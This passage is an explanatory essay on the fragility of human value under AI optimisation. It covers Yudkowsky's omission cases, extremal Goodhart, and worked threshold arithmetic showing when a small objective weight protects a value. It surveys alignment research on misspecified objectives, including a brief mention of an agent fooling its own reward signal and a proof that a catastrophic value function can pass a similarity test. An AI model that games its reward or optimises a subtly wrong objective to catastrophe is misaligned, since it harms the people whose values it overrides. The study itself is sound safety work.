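# Fragile values and small weights: when steep losses protect a value that an objective underweights

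## What it means to say that human value is fragile

The thesis that human value is fragile holds that people care about many separate things, and a future with nearly all of them but missing one could still be worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for it in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. The thesis has since become a common reason for expecting a powerful AI system with almost the right goals to do enormous harm. Yudkowsky's examples concern agents that give no weight to something people care about, which leaves open what happens when an agent values that thing, but far less than people do. An agent that maximises a weighted sum may give up any component whose weight is below one half, but if the penalty for losing the component is steep enough, a much smaller weight could protect it.

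### Yudkowsky's cases

The main claim of Yudkowsky's essay is that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.) The future need not resemble the present, and he would welcome as a success a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand. He expects failure to produce a dull universe, tiled with paperclips or something else that nobody would miss.

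A mind that had nearly all of human value but lacked boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings people most enjoy, but did not care whether they corresponded to anything real, would feel that it was making a discovery, finding a perfect lover or helping a friend while doing none of these things. Conversely, an agent with every human value except the valuing of subjective experience would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is less sure of this last case, because he does not quite know whether such an optimiser is possible and admits that consciousness still confuses him.

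He concludes from these cases that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless. He adds that other single losses would not have this effect. So the thesis requires only a few critical dimensions, and it allows that people could lose many other things with only modest harm.

Yudkowsky distinguishes variety as an end from variety as a means, in answer to the objection that an intelligent enough mind would restore a missing taste for variety because variety is useful to any agent. Any agent that learns has a reason to try new things until it has found a good option. After that, further exploration loses more than it gains, and the agent does best by repeating the best option found so far. On his account, the human appetite for steady novelty is a particular product of evolution, and most possible maximisers would have no reason to share it. They would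 not see its absence as a mistake either, because they would lack the standard that makes it one. He refers readers to his earlier posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, by his own estimate about three quarters of them, for the rest of the argument. The essay itself gives the conclusion and some striking cases, but does not restate the background arguments for readers who reject them.

Yudkowsky wrote that "Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile," naming two properties that are easy to confuse. Complexity is how much information a full statement of our values would take, and fragility is how much value would be lost through an error in that statement. Neither implies the other. A digital photograph is complex but not fragile, since it takes millions of numbers to state but a hundred wrong pixels barely spoil it. The product of two quantities is simple to state but fragile, because a zero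 in either makes the whole product zero. If human value has both properties, they compound, because a long statement offers many places to leave something out and some of those omissions would be ruinous.

### The broader version: small differences under extreme optimisation

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, observes in *An even deeper atheism* that readers of Yudkowsky easily draw the wider lesson that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function (the function that scores outcomes for an agent) tends to produce something valueless or horrible. Yudkowsky has at times encouraged this reading. Carlsmith quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that if one begins to mutate it, the value that the corresponding AI creates "falls off rapidly".

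This is much stronger than the original claim. Each of Yudkowsky's cases removes one whole component of human values, whereas the broader version covers any small change, including a change of emphasis. It also makes the intensity of the optimisation part of the claim, which the 2009 essay does not do explicitly. Human values have no special standing in it, so any two slightly different sets of values should diverge under strong enough optimisation, whether they belong to a person and a machine or to two neighbours.

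The closest thing to a formal argument for the fragility of human value that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy, an objective used because the true value is unknown or hard to state, to stop tracking the true value once an agent optimises the proxy strongly. In the extremal variant, the true utility function and a slightly wrong one correlate reasonably well over the outcomes that people ordinarily meet. But an extreme optimiser searches a far larger space of outcomes, where the correlation breaks down. If it breaks down completely, the highest possible score on the wrong function is no evidence of an outcome's true worth, and the best estimate of that worth is the average over the whole space. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth roughly nothing to most people, so they should expect the optimiser's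 chosen outcome to be worth roughly nothing too.

Carlsmith does not call this airtight, and notes that somebody still has to explain when and why the correlation fails. A line of arithmetic shows how much hangs on that. Write V for the true value and P for the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε at any outcome within the agent's reach. The agent picks p, the outcome with the highest P. Let v be the outcome with the highest V. Then

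V(p) ≥ P(p) − ε ≥ P(v) − ε ≥ V(v) − 2ε.

If a proxy is never off from the true value by more than ε, an agent that optimises the proxy loses at most 2ε, however hard it optimises. A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere is therefore close to harmless, and disaster requires a proxy that is badly wrong for some outcome the agent can reach. People who say that "slightly wrong" values lead to ruin must mean values that look nearly right in familiar cases but are far off in others.

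Carlsmith also points out that the argument sets no lower limit on the size of the difference in values, so it ought to apply between human beings. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. The two are very close in daily life, but at the extreme a classical utilitarian seeks a universe full of bliss and a negative utilitarian seeks an empty one. Some of Carlsmith's own friends endorse values that would permit endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of pleasant illusion, and by Yudkowsky's standards those friends would destroy all value. A person who followed the reasoning to its end could trust nobody else with the future, not even a later self whose values had changed a little after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't go nearly that far, because he thinks a great many humans would do much better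 than paperclips. He suggests that if the argument fails for differences between people, we may learn something about AI systems from how it fails.

### How fragile, and to what?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that Yudkowsky's examples support the broader version at all. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) says the examples show that value is not resilient to having components "moved to zero". ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) She finds this an odd sense of "fragile", since it implies little about smaller disturbances. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but when Grace wrote, machine-learning systems that had learned from photographs were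 producing faces with almost no gross errors of that kind. Somebody trying to write down human values from memory might likewise leave out boredom. She suggests that this may have been close to the plan in 2009, and that people then kept the conclusion after the methods had changed.

Grace also argues that human values differ from person to person, and perhaps from one course of reflection to another within the same person, so the target is a region rather than a single point. A future shaped by an AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse in expectation than one in the hands of some other human. The important question is then how close is close enough, and she says nobody knows. She also says she cannot describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic. She considers a system that values satisfaction "a smidgen more relative to joy than it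 should", and does not see why that should be a moral disaster even across the cosmos. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her list point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*.

A weakness of the face comparison is that a system that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas extremal Goodhart concerns an agent that searches for the highest-scoring outcome. Good performance on typical cases does not show what that agent would find at the maximum. Grace's objection to the original essay is still logically correct, though. A function can collapse when one of its inputs goes to zero and still barely change when that input falls by a tenth, so the deletion cases do not show which smaller changes matter.

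Grace had voiced similar doubts in an earlier post, and Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, replied that fragility measures how much the value of the final outcome changes when something at the start changes, given some process that leads from the start to the outcome. In his view, the question "is value fragile?" has no definite answer until the parties specify the change and the process. The change might be to the utility function of an agent that maximises expected utility, or to the training of a system that learns human values from examples. The process matters too, because a flawed objective may lead to ruin when a maximiser pursues it but not when a milder agent does, such as a quantiliser, which picks at random from among the better options instead of taking the very best. Two people who agree about human values may therefore give different answers if one imagines a maximiser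 that quickly takes over the world, which makes value look fragile, and the other imagines slow change with many chances of correction.

Turner also identified a missing step in the headline claim, since a future that nobody optimises for human values is not necessarily worthless. He filled the gap by arguing that a future decent by human standards uses resources, and that most other purposes would be better served by using those resources for something else. The question then becomes one of trade-offs between human values and a competing purpose.

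### Components, weights and three kinds of error

A simple way to fill in Turner's two blanks is to let the thing that changes be the importance an agent gives to one of the goods it values, and let the process be an agent choosing the available outcome that scores highest.

Suppose that the agent plans a person's life, and that only novelty (A) and enjoyment (B) are at stake. These are the *components*, the separate things that a person or an agent values. Each outcome contains a component at some *level*, here from 0 for none to 1 for as much as possible. The agent's *objective* is the function it in fact maximises. The *true value* is the function by which the people concerned would judge the outcome, and the objective may misstate it. In both functions each component has a *weight*, the number that multiplies it, and the weights sum to 1. With w for the weight of novelty, the objective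 is

w·f(level of novelty) + (1 − w)·f(level of enjoyment),

where f converts a level into worth. Using the same f for both puts the components on a common scale. Some such *normalisation* is necessary, since otherwise doubling the units of novelty would have the same effect as doubling its weight.

Suppose the people concerned weight novelty and enjoyment equally, and let f, the value of each component at a given level, be −1 at level 0, 0.6 at level 0.2, 0.9 at level 0.7 and 1 at level 1. These are *diminishing returns*, because each further unit is worth less than the last. With *linear returns*, each unit would be worth as much as the last. The agent can choose between two lives. One is Yudkowsky's loop, with novelty at 0 and enjoyment at 1, and its true value is ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0. The other is a varied life with novelty at 0.2 and enjoyment at 0.7, and its true value is ½(0.6) + ½(0.9)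 = 0.75. A life with novelty at 1 and enjoyment at 0 would also have a true value of 0, so each component is critical in Yudkowsky's sense.

If worth were a plain weighted sum of levels, losing a component with weight w would leave 1 − w of the best possible total. Two components could each be critical only if both weights were close to 1, which is impossible because the weights sum to 1. So anyone who fully accepts Yudkowsky's thesis must hold that the true value is not a plain weighted sum, and that worth drops steeply as certain components approach level 0.

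An agent's objective can depart from the true value in several ways, and the outcomes differ:

| Objective | Loop | Varied life | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value: novelty weighted 0.5, diminishing returns | 0 | 0.75 | varied life |
| Omission: novelty weighted 0 | 1 | 0.9 | loop |
| Underweighting: novelty weighted 0.1, diminishing returns | 0.8 | 0.87 | varied life |
| Right weight, wrong shape: novelty weighted 0.5, linear returns | 0.5 | 0.45 | loop |

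*Omission* is a weight of exactly zero. All of Yudkowsky's cases are omissions, since the mind in the loop has no concern for variety at all. *Underweighting* is a positive weight that is smaller than the component's weight in the true value. Grace's example of satisfaction and joy is a mild underweighting of joy. The remaining error is to give a component the right weight but the wrong returns. An objective with this error might give novelty its full weight of one half but treat the last unit of it as worth no more than any other, so the agent trades that last unit away for a little extra enjoyment.

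The size of the error in a weight is a poor guide to the damage. In this example, cutting the weight of novelty from 0.5 to 0.1 does no harm, while leaving it at 0.5 with the wrong returns loses all the value. A positive weight can still be too small. At 0.05, the agent goes back to the loop, which scores 0.9 against 0.885 for the alternative. The smallest weight that still protects novelty depends on how bad the loss of novelty is by the agent's own objective, and on how much enjoyment the agent gains by accepting that loss.

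## Why one half is the threshold when losses are not steep

### A robot with two possible rewards

The smallest weight that protects a component is easiest to find when returns are linear and the agent must choose which of two components to have in full. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, describes such a case in *When Goodharting is optimal*. A robot on a short row of squares can step left, step right or stay put on each turn. One candidate reward function gives it 1 for every turn on the left-hand square, and the other gives it 1 for every turn on the right-hand square. The robot cannot find out which function is correct, and it assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left-hand one and 49.9% to the right-hand one.

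Its best policy is to go left and stay there. A turn on the left is worth 0.501 in expectation and a turn on the right 0.499, and the trip across the centre earns nothing under either function. So one function gets everything and the other nothing, although their probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The probabilities act exactly as weights would, so an agent that was certain of its goals and weighted time on the left at 0.501 and time on the right at 0.499 would behave in the same way.

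Armstrong grants that this feels wrong, but he argues that the policy is better by both reward functions *ex ante*, before anyone knows the probabilities. He considers an agent that cares only about right-hand reward. The agent is told that a robot will be unsure between right-hand reward and a rival, that the robot can't earn both at once or learn which is correct, and that each is equally likely to turn out the more probable. Armstrong says emphatically that this agent should want the robot to maximise whichever is more probable. That policy offers an even chance of full reward on every turn, or 0.5 per turn on average, whereas a robot that moved back and forth would spend half its turns on the centre square and only a quarter on the right. (Choosing a side at random or following the less probable function would do just as well, since all three are the same gamble beforehand.) The agent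 can complain only *ex post*, once it knows that the probabilities went against it.

Constant shuttling is a weak alternative, though, because a robot that crossed over once in a very long run would waste almost nothing and give each side nearly 0.5 per turn. The argument depends instead on linear returns, which make an agent indifferent between half the reward for certain and an even chance of all of it. Few people feel that way about friendship or freedom. Armstrong thinks we fear outcomes like the robot's because our values are not linear, and he notes that even mild diminishing returns would keep the robot visiting both squares.

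The approval also depends on the chance being even. Armstrong points out that people who worry about AI systems usually expect the true values to have the lower probability, because those values are complicated and a learning process tends to favour simple candidates. Someone who expects this has no reason to accept the gamble.

The threshold of one half also depends on equal stakes. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) examines the rule of following whichever moral theory one finds most credible. Suppose an agent divides its credence (its degree of belief) equally between two theories. It expects news that will raise its credence in one of them to ½ + ε, where ε is less than ¼, but it doesn't yet know which one. After the news, it will choose between an option worth 5 by the favoured theory and 1 by the other, and an option worth 4 by both. If the agent plans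 to follow the favoured theory, each theory values that plan in advance at 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4. With ε at 0.1, the plan is worth 3.4. Following the more credible theory can therefore be worse in advance by the standards of both theories.

An agent that maximised the credence-weighted sum would avoid this by taking the option worth 4. Armstrong treats "follow the likelier function" as a shortcut that agrees with the weighted sum only because his two rewards exclude each other and are equally easy to earn.

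### What a weight above one half guarantees

The robot's behaviour is an instance of a more general result. Let A be the component at issue and B everything else, both with linear returns and with levels scaled from 0 to 1, and let the agent maximise wA + (1 − w)B. Suppose that at least one available option puts A at 1. Even if that option leaves B at 0, it scores w. The option that the agent picks, with A at level a and B at level b, must score at least as well:

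wa + (1 − w)b ≥ w.

Since b cannot exceed 1, it follows that wa ≥ w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, and dividing by w gives

a ≥ 2 − 1/w.

| Weight of A | Lowest level at which A can end up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |

No stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions. For example, an agent could face two options, one with A at 1 and B at 0, the other with A at 2 − 1/w and B at 1. The first scores w. The second scores w(2 − 1/w) + (1 − w), which is also w, so the smallest improvement to the second option makes the agent choose it. If w is 0.6, A then falls from 1 to about one third, even though it has most of the weight in the objective.

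The guarantee disappears when w, the weight on A, is below ½. If one option has A at 1 and B at 0, and the other has A at 0 and B at 1, they score w and 1 − w, so the agent takes the second whenever w is below ½. At exactly ½ the options tie, and the agent may choose either.

A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* comes close to stating this condition. The Pareto boundary is the set of policies from which neither reward can increase without the other decreasing. The commenter observes that when this boundary is a straight line, even moderate beliefs lead to extreme policies, and rescaling the rewards only moves the "tipping point". If the line runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the tipping point is one half.

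Because the weights sum to 1, at most one component of an objective can have a weight above one half. So an agent with linear returns guarantees at most one of the things people value, even if it copies their weights perfectly. If people value ten things about equally, the agent guarantees none of them.

### When less than half is enough

One half is the threshold for a guarantee that holds whatever the options are. The proof uses the worst case for A, in which keeping any of A means giving up all of B. Most choices involve a less severe tradeoff, so a smaller weight can be enough to protect A. Suppose the agent can keep A at 1 while B stays at 0.75. Abandoning A then gains at most 0.25 of B, so any weight above 0.2 keeps A from falling to 0. At a weight of 0.2, the loss (0.2 × 1) equals the gain (0.8 × 0.25).

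A good compromise protects an underweighted value even more. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Rebecca, who is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can choose a decadent life with almost no self-realisation, or a life of seclusion and study with almost no pleasure. She can also choose a middle path, with one fewer cocktail on the beach than the decadent life and one fewer morning of contemplation than the life of study. Suppose the middle path scores 0.99 on both goods, and each extreme scores 1 on one good and 0 on the other. The middle path then has the highest weighted sum at any weight between 0.01 and 0.99.

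Armstrong makes the same point with a less generous compromise. He adds two places for the robot to stand. One scores 0.7 on the left-hand function and 0.5 on the right-hand one, and the other scores the reverse. The robot that gives the left-hand function a probability of 50.1% now chooses the first of these, because its expected score is 0.6002, against 0.501 for the far left. The less likely function then gets half of its maximum. The robot prefers one of the compromises as long as the less likely function has a probability above 0.375, and below that it goes back to the extreme.

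Armstrong also reverses the case, with options that give one function 1.5 and the other −0.1. The robot then takes the option that favours the likelier function and harms the other. He attributes the difference to the shape of the Pareto boundary. When the boundary bulges outwards, a middling outcome gives every reward function something and a small error in the probabilities does little harm, but when it is flat, a small error can move the outcome from one end to the other.

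The hostile case is the worst case only if A can reach its maximum. If the best available option for A puts A at 0.5 and B at 0, that option scores 0.5w, and the agent prefers A at 0 and B at 1 unless w is above two thirds. So a component that has already been partly lost, or that the agent's resources can only partly provide, may need more than half of the weight. For one half to be the threshold, the scale from 0 to 1 has to cover only the outcomes the agent can still bring about.

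At the other extreme, a tiny weight can settle a choice when all other considerations rank the options equally. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this principle Dominance. If some theories in which a person has credence favour one option, and all the others rank the two options equally, the person should take the favoured one. They discuss Bob, who has two routes home of the same length and effort. One passes great works of architecture, which he knows he won't enjoy. He thinks it unlikely that seeing beautiful things makes a life go better, but he isn't certain, so he should take that route.

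A positive weight differs from an omission in this respect, since an agent with a weight of 0 on beauty would have no preference between Bob's routes. But the protection is very weak, because at a weight of 0.001, a gain of just over 0.001 in the level of everything else outweighs the total loss of the component. A person choosing between two routes may well face a tie, but an agent that searches through a vast number of options will usually find one that is slightly better for its main concerns. If a component uses any resources at all, as Turner argued that most human goods do, sacrificing it is an obvious way to get that improvement.

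### Many components: plurality or majority

So far we have treated everything other than A as a single rival. With several rivals, the weight A needs depends on whether one option can satisfy them all.

Suppose an agent divides a budget of 1 among four components with weights 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and each component's level equals its share of the budget. A unit spent on the first component adds 0.3 to the score and a unit spent on any other adds less, so the agent spends the whole budget on the first, even though its weight is less than one half. With a hundred components, the largest weight could be only slightly above 0.01 and its component would still get the whole budget.

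Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor with this problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019). James can give to a project against poverty or to one for animal welfare, and he is unsure how much animal suffering matters. If each project's value is linear in the money it receives, he maximises expected moral value by giving the whole sum to one project, unless the two tie exactly, in which case every split is equally good. Many people in his position are strongly inclined to split the money.

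Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider treating the moral theories as parties to a negotiation and using the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains together instead of adding them. With linear values, and with each theory's worst outcome as the fallback if negotiations fail, this method splits the money in proportion to James's credences. But it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin. They suspect that either the values in such cases aren't linear or splitting isn't better. Armstrong's *ex ante* argument relied on the same indifference between a half share and an even chance, and the donors' reluctance is some evidence that people do not have linear returns in mind.

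If one use of the budget puts all three smaller components in the budget example at 1, their weights add up to 0.7, and the component with weight 0.3 gets nothing. A component is safe against every such combination only if its weight is more than half the total. Yudkowsky's loop has the same structure, since one superb experience, repeated for ever, may score highly on pleasure, beauty, excitement and comfort together. Novelty could then lose to the sum of their weights even if it had the largest single weight in the objective.

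### Weighted votes and favourite theories

The distinction between a plurality and a majority is familiar from voting, which philosophers have compared at length to decisions under moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat each moral theory as a voter whose vote is weighted by the decision-maker's credence in that theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. They note that under plurality voting, a group with more than half of the votes would have a "dictatorship by majority". They describe My Favourite Theory as a "tyranny of the plurality", because the largest party decides everything even if it is far short of half.

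Their example is Kira's dinner. She can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and her credence is spread over four views:

| View | Credence | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters too | 30% | linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | linguine, lentil curry |

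Under My Favourite Theory, she should order the pork pie, even though she has 60% credence in views that forbid it. A rule that picks the option most likely to be permissible adds up the weights of the views that permit each dish, and it favours the linguine with 50%. A weighted sum that scores every permissible dish at 1 and every impermissible one at 0 gives the same answer. Newberry and Ord think maximising expected moral value would probably favour the lentil curry, since the matter is far more serious on the views that forbid the other dishes than on the human-centred view.

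Another problem with My Favourite Theory is that its verdict depends on how one counts theories. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty*, a person has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, so she follows utilitarianism. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each 30%. Both versions recommend the same act in her case, but the rival now has the highest credence, so under the rule she must follow the rival. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) defended the rule in *In defence of my favourite theory*, arguing that it gives consistent choices over time and does not require comparing value between theories. Gustafsson later argued for giving it up, partly on the basis of his case of the coming news.

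Dividing a component of a weighted sum does not change the outcome when the same resources serve all its parts, because their weights still add up. For example, splitting enjoyment, weighted 0.6, into two kinds weighted 0.3 each changes nothing if the same spending provides both. But if each kind needs its own share of the budget, novelty, weighted 0.4, gets everything. Predicting which values will survive therefore requires knowing which ones the same resources can serve, as well as their weights.

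Maximising a weighted sum also differs from majority rule, even though both have a threshold of one half. Newberry and Ord compare maximising a weighted sum with range voting, in which each voter scores every option and the highest total wins. A bloc with 60% of the votes always gets its first choice under majority rule. Under range voting with scores from 0 to 1, it is guaranteed only that the winner will be an option it scores at 0.33 or more.

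The two rules give different answers in a case where a judge must choose a verdict. In MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's version, the judge, Julia, is confident that the defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, call for a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% in one that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. Under My Favourite Theory she should convict, though she has 65% credence in theories that rank conviction last. If each theory scores its options at 1, 0.5 and 0, a retrial has the highest weighted total at 0.67, compared with 0.48 for acquittal and 0.35 for conviction.

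If her credence in the first theory rises to 60% and the ratio between the other two stays the same, majority rule would convict, but the weighted sum still narrowly favours a retrial, by 0.605 to 0.6. A retrial is only the second-best option under the first theory, but it wins because the weighted sum, unlike majority rule, takes into account how much worse a conviction would be under the other two.

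Some ways of putting theories on a common scale remove that advantage. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss Ted Lockhart's proposal to set each theory's best available option at 1 and its worst at 0, separately for each decision. When two theories disagree about two options, the options then score (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weighted sum favors the option preferred by the theory with more than half the weight, whatever the original stakes were. The threshold is therefore one half in every such choice, not only in the worst case.

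When the scale preserves the size of the stakes, a theory with a smaller weight can decide the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person with 51% credence in a theory that finds one option slightly better and 49% in a theory that finds it enormously worse. My Favourite Theory chooses that option, but a weighted sum rejects it once the loss under the second theory is more than about 4% larger than the gain under the first. In extreme cases, the same arithmetic leads to what Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, call fanaticism, where a theory with very low credence dominates an agent's behaviour because it assigns such high stakes.

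## How a steep loss lowers the weight that is needed

### Comparing the loss with the gain

An agent that maximises a weighted sum gives up a component when it gains more elsewhere than it loses. Suppose it has a decent option available, in which A is intact and B is at a tolerable level. Let L be the worth that A would lose under some other option, and let c be the most that any available option could add to B. L and c are amounts of worth according to the agent's own objective, before it multiplies them by the weights. Leaving the decent option then takes wL off the score and adds at most (1 − w)c, so the agent refuses whenever wL > (1 − w)c. Solving for w gives the threshold weight:

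w > c/(c + L).

| Loss to A, as a multiple of the most B could gain | Threshold weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

When the stakes are equal, as in the robot's choice between two squares, the threshold is one half. The stakes were unequal in the choice between the varied life and the loop, where moving to the loop lowers the worth of novelty from 0.6 to −1 and raises the worth of enjoyment from 0.9 to 1. So L is 1.6, c is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.059, which is why a weight of 0.1 protected novelty and a weight of 0.05 didn't. With linear returns, the same move loses 0.2 of novelty and gains 0.3 of enjoyment, so the threshold is 0.6 and even a weight of one half was too small.

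The inequality does not guarantee that the agent will choose the decent option. It may prefer a third option that damages A by less than L. Whatever it chooses, the damage to A is at most

c(1 − w)/w,

which is 9c at a weight of 0.1 and 99c at a weight of 0.01. A small weight therefore leaves room for a lot of moderate harm, and it protects A best when there is a cliff, with A either nearly intact or far below. A series of small concessions can't get round the limit, because the agent makes each one only if it raises the score, and the final outcome must still score at least as well as the decent option did. The guarantee for linear returns in the previous section is a special case. If the decent option has A at 1 and B at 0, then c is 1, A loses at most (1 − w)/w, and its level stays at or above 2 − 1/w.

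Only the ratio of L to c matters, so a small gain protects A just as well as a steep loss. That is why Rebecca's middle path needed a weight of just over 0.01 on either good, even with linear returns.

### A steep loss that is expensive to prevent

The cost of keeping A intact is easiest to see when the agent divides a budget of 1. Suppose A is worth 1 if it receives at least a share s of the budget, and 0 if it receives less. B has linear returns, so it is worth whatever share it receives. The decent option is to spend s on A and the rest on B. Abandoning A loses 1 and frees s for B, so the threshold is

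s/(1 + s).

| Share of the budget that A needs | Threshold weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |

When A needs 1% of the budget, an agent that gives it a weight of 0.02 provides the full 1% and leaves 99% for B. An agent with a weight of 0.6 makes the same choice, since A has no use for more. But when A needs 90% of the budget, the weight needed to protect it is almost what it would be if A had linear returns, so the sudden collapse makes hardly any difference. A component can be as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks novelty is and still have almost no protection if it needs most of the budget.

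A worse collapse can offset the need for a larger share of the budget. If the collapse loses L instead of 1, the threshold becomes s/(s + L), where s is the share the component needs. A component that needs 90% of the budget has a threshold of 0.0099, the same as one that needs 1%, if its collapse is 90 times as bad. The share also depends on the agent's wealth, because a fixed need takes a smaller share of a larger budget.

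A steep loss stops helping when the rival component's loss is equally steep and the budget can't cover both. Suppose A and B each collapse with less than 60% of the budget, and each collapse loses 99. Saving B at A's expense then gains 99 and loses 99, so the threshold weight goes back to one half. Making both collapses a thousand times worse would not change that threshold. Anyone who relies on a steep loss to protect friendship or freedom is assuming that the resources would otherwise go to something like a little more pleasure or a few more paperclips, and not to another component that is close to collapse.

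### Adding a small error to a correct objective

Armstrong used a steep objective in an early argument that values are more robust than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. In *On the fragility of values*, he imagines a correct utility function U with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. U equals its lowest component, so that none of them gets lost. If the programmers forget autonomy, the agent maximises the minimum of the other ninety-nine. It does not raise autonomy above zero, so the result scores about zero on U. Armstrong agrees that values are fragile in this sense.

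He then supposes that the programmers get U right, but that the agent's objective also contains an unwanted term W, which is always between 0 and 1. Let p be the outcome that maximises U + W, and let u be the outcome that maximises U alone. Since p scores at least as well as u on the combined objective,

U(p) ≥ U(u) + W(u) − W(p) ≥ U(u) − 1.

The unwanted term lowers U by at most one unit, however hard the agent optimises. Armstrong assumes that one unit of U is a small loss, and concludes that values are reasonably robust once somebody has fully specified them.

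The argument extends to an agent that gives U very little weight. If it maximises wU + (1 − w)W, the same reasoning with c equal to 1 shows that it loses at most (1 − w)/w units of U. At a weight of 0.01, that is 99 units. If the best reachable world scores a million on U, a loss of 99 is trivial, but if it scores 50, the agent may give up all of it. The limit on W protects U. If W could grow without limit, there would be no largest gain c, and no positive weight on U would be enough.

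Armstrong's minimum is about as steep as an objective can be, and commenters on his post pointed out drawbacks of this. One imagined thousands of interventions that would each multiply 999 components by a thousand but lower one component by 0.001%. An agent that maximises the minimum would reject them all if that component was already the lowest. Another commenter noted that if two values often require different choices, the agent may end up with very little of either.

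Another objection was that a component may be plentiful even if nobody aims at it. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. If autonomy is useful for producing the other components, abandoning it brings no gain in them, so c is zero or less and any positive weight protects autonomy. Armstrong replied that most things are not by-products of this kind, since industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules.

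### Why being close everywhere is more than the agent needs

Armstrong's result is a case of the bound derived earlier, which says that an agent loses at most 2ε if its objective is always within ε of the true value. Subtracting ½ from W doesn't change the agent's choices, and the resulting objective is always within ½ of U. The agent therefore loses at most 2 × ½ = 1 unit, as Armstrong concludes.

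But the bound rarely explains why a small weight is enough. Suppose A is worth 1 when intact and −99 when it collapses, with nothing in between, and B ranges from 0 to 1. People weight the two equally, but the agent gives A a weight of only 0.1. An outcome in which A collapses and B is at its best has a true value of −49 but scores −9 on the agent's objective. The objective is off by 40, so the bound permits a loss of at least 80, which makes it too loose to be useful. Yet the agent would never choose that outcome, even though it greatly underestimates the harm, because keeping A intact scores at least 0.1.

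*Bounding Goodhart's Law* gives a more precise account of which errors matter. It compares the policy that an agent follows under an approximate reward function with some other policy, such as the best one, and divides the shortfall in true reward into three parts:

- how far the approximation underrates the comparison policy;
- how far the agent's policy falls short of the comparison policy by the approximate reward;
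- how far the approximation overrates the agent's own policy.

The shortfall is at most the sum of the three parts. If the agent maximises the approximate reward, the middle part is zero or less. If the approximation is never off by more than ε, each of the other two is at most ε, which gives the usual bound of 2ε. But an approximation that is too low for outcomes neither policy would reach does no harm. One that is too high for a terrible outcome also does no harm as long as the agent still has something better to do, as with the agent that values the collapse of A at −9. The comparison policy need not be the best one, so people could compare the agent's policy with what a competent human would do. Then the only thing the approximation must not underrate is what that human would do.

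A wrong weight is harmless only while it stays on the safe side of the threshold. In the example of the two lives, an agent that gives novelty a weight of 0.05 values the right things but still chooses the loop. The post's moral, "Assigning the wrong value to the right things is not too bad," fits the distinction between omission and underweighting, but it is too generous as a general rule.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a uniform limit on error is often unrealistic. He thinks people can more plausibly hope for a low average error over some collection of cases, such as the plans humans would think of. The error may still be enormous in a few cases, for example where the agent finds a way to fool its own reward signal, and a maximiser may well choose one of those.

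### Passing a test of similarity

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that an average guarantee rules out little. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to human values. The agent then optimises the world with ever greater power. The value function counts as catastrophic if this drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point or optimisation method.

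In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the test permits the agent to be wrong about a certain fraction of them. If people rate no state as perfect, then a catastrophic function can pass as soon as the test permits a single wrong state. The proof takes the state that people like least and gives it a value of 1. For example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, and its values match human values for three of the four settings:

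| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

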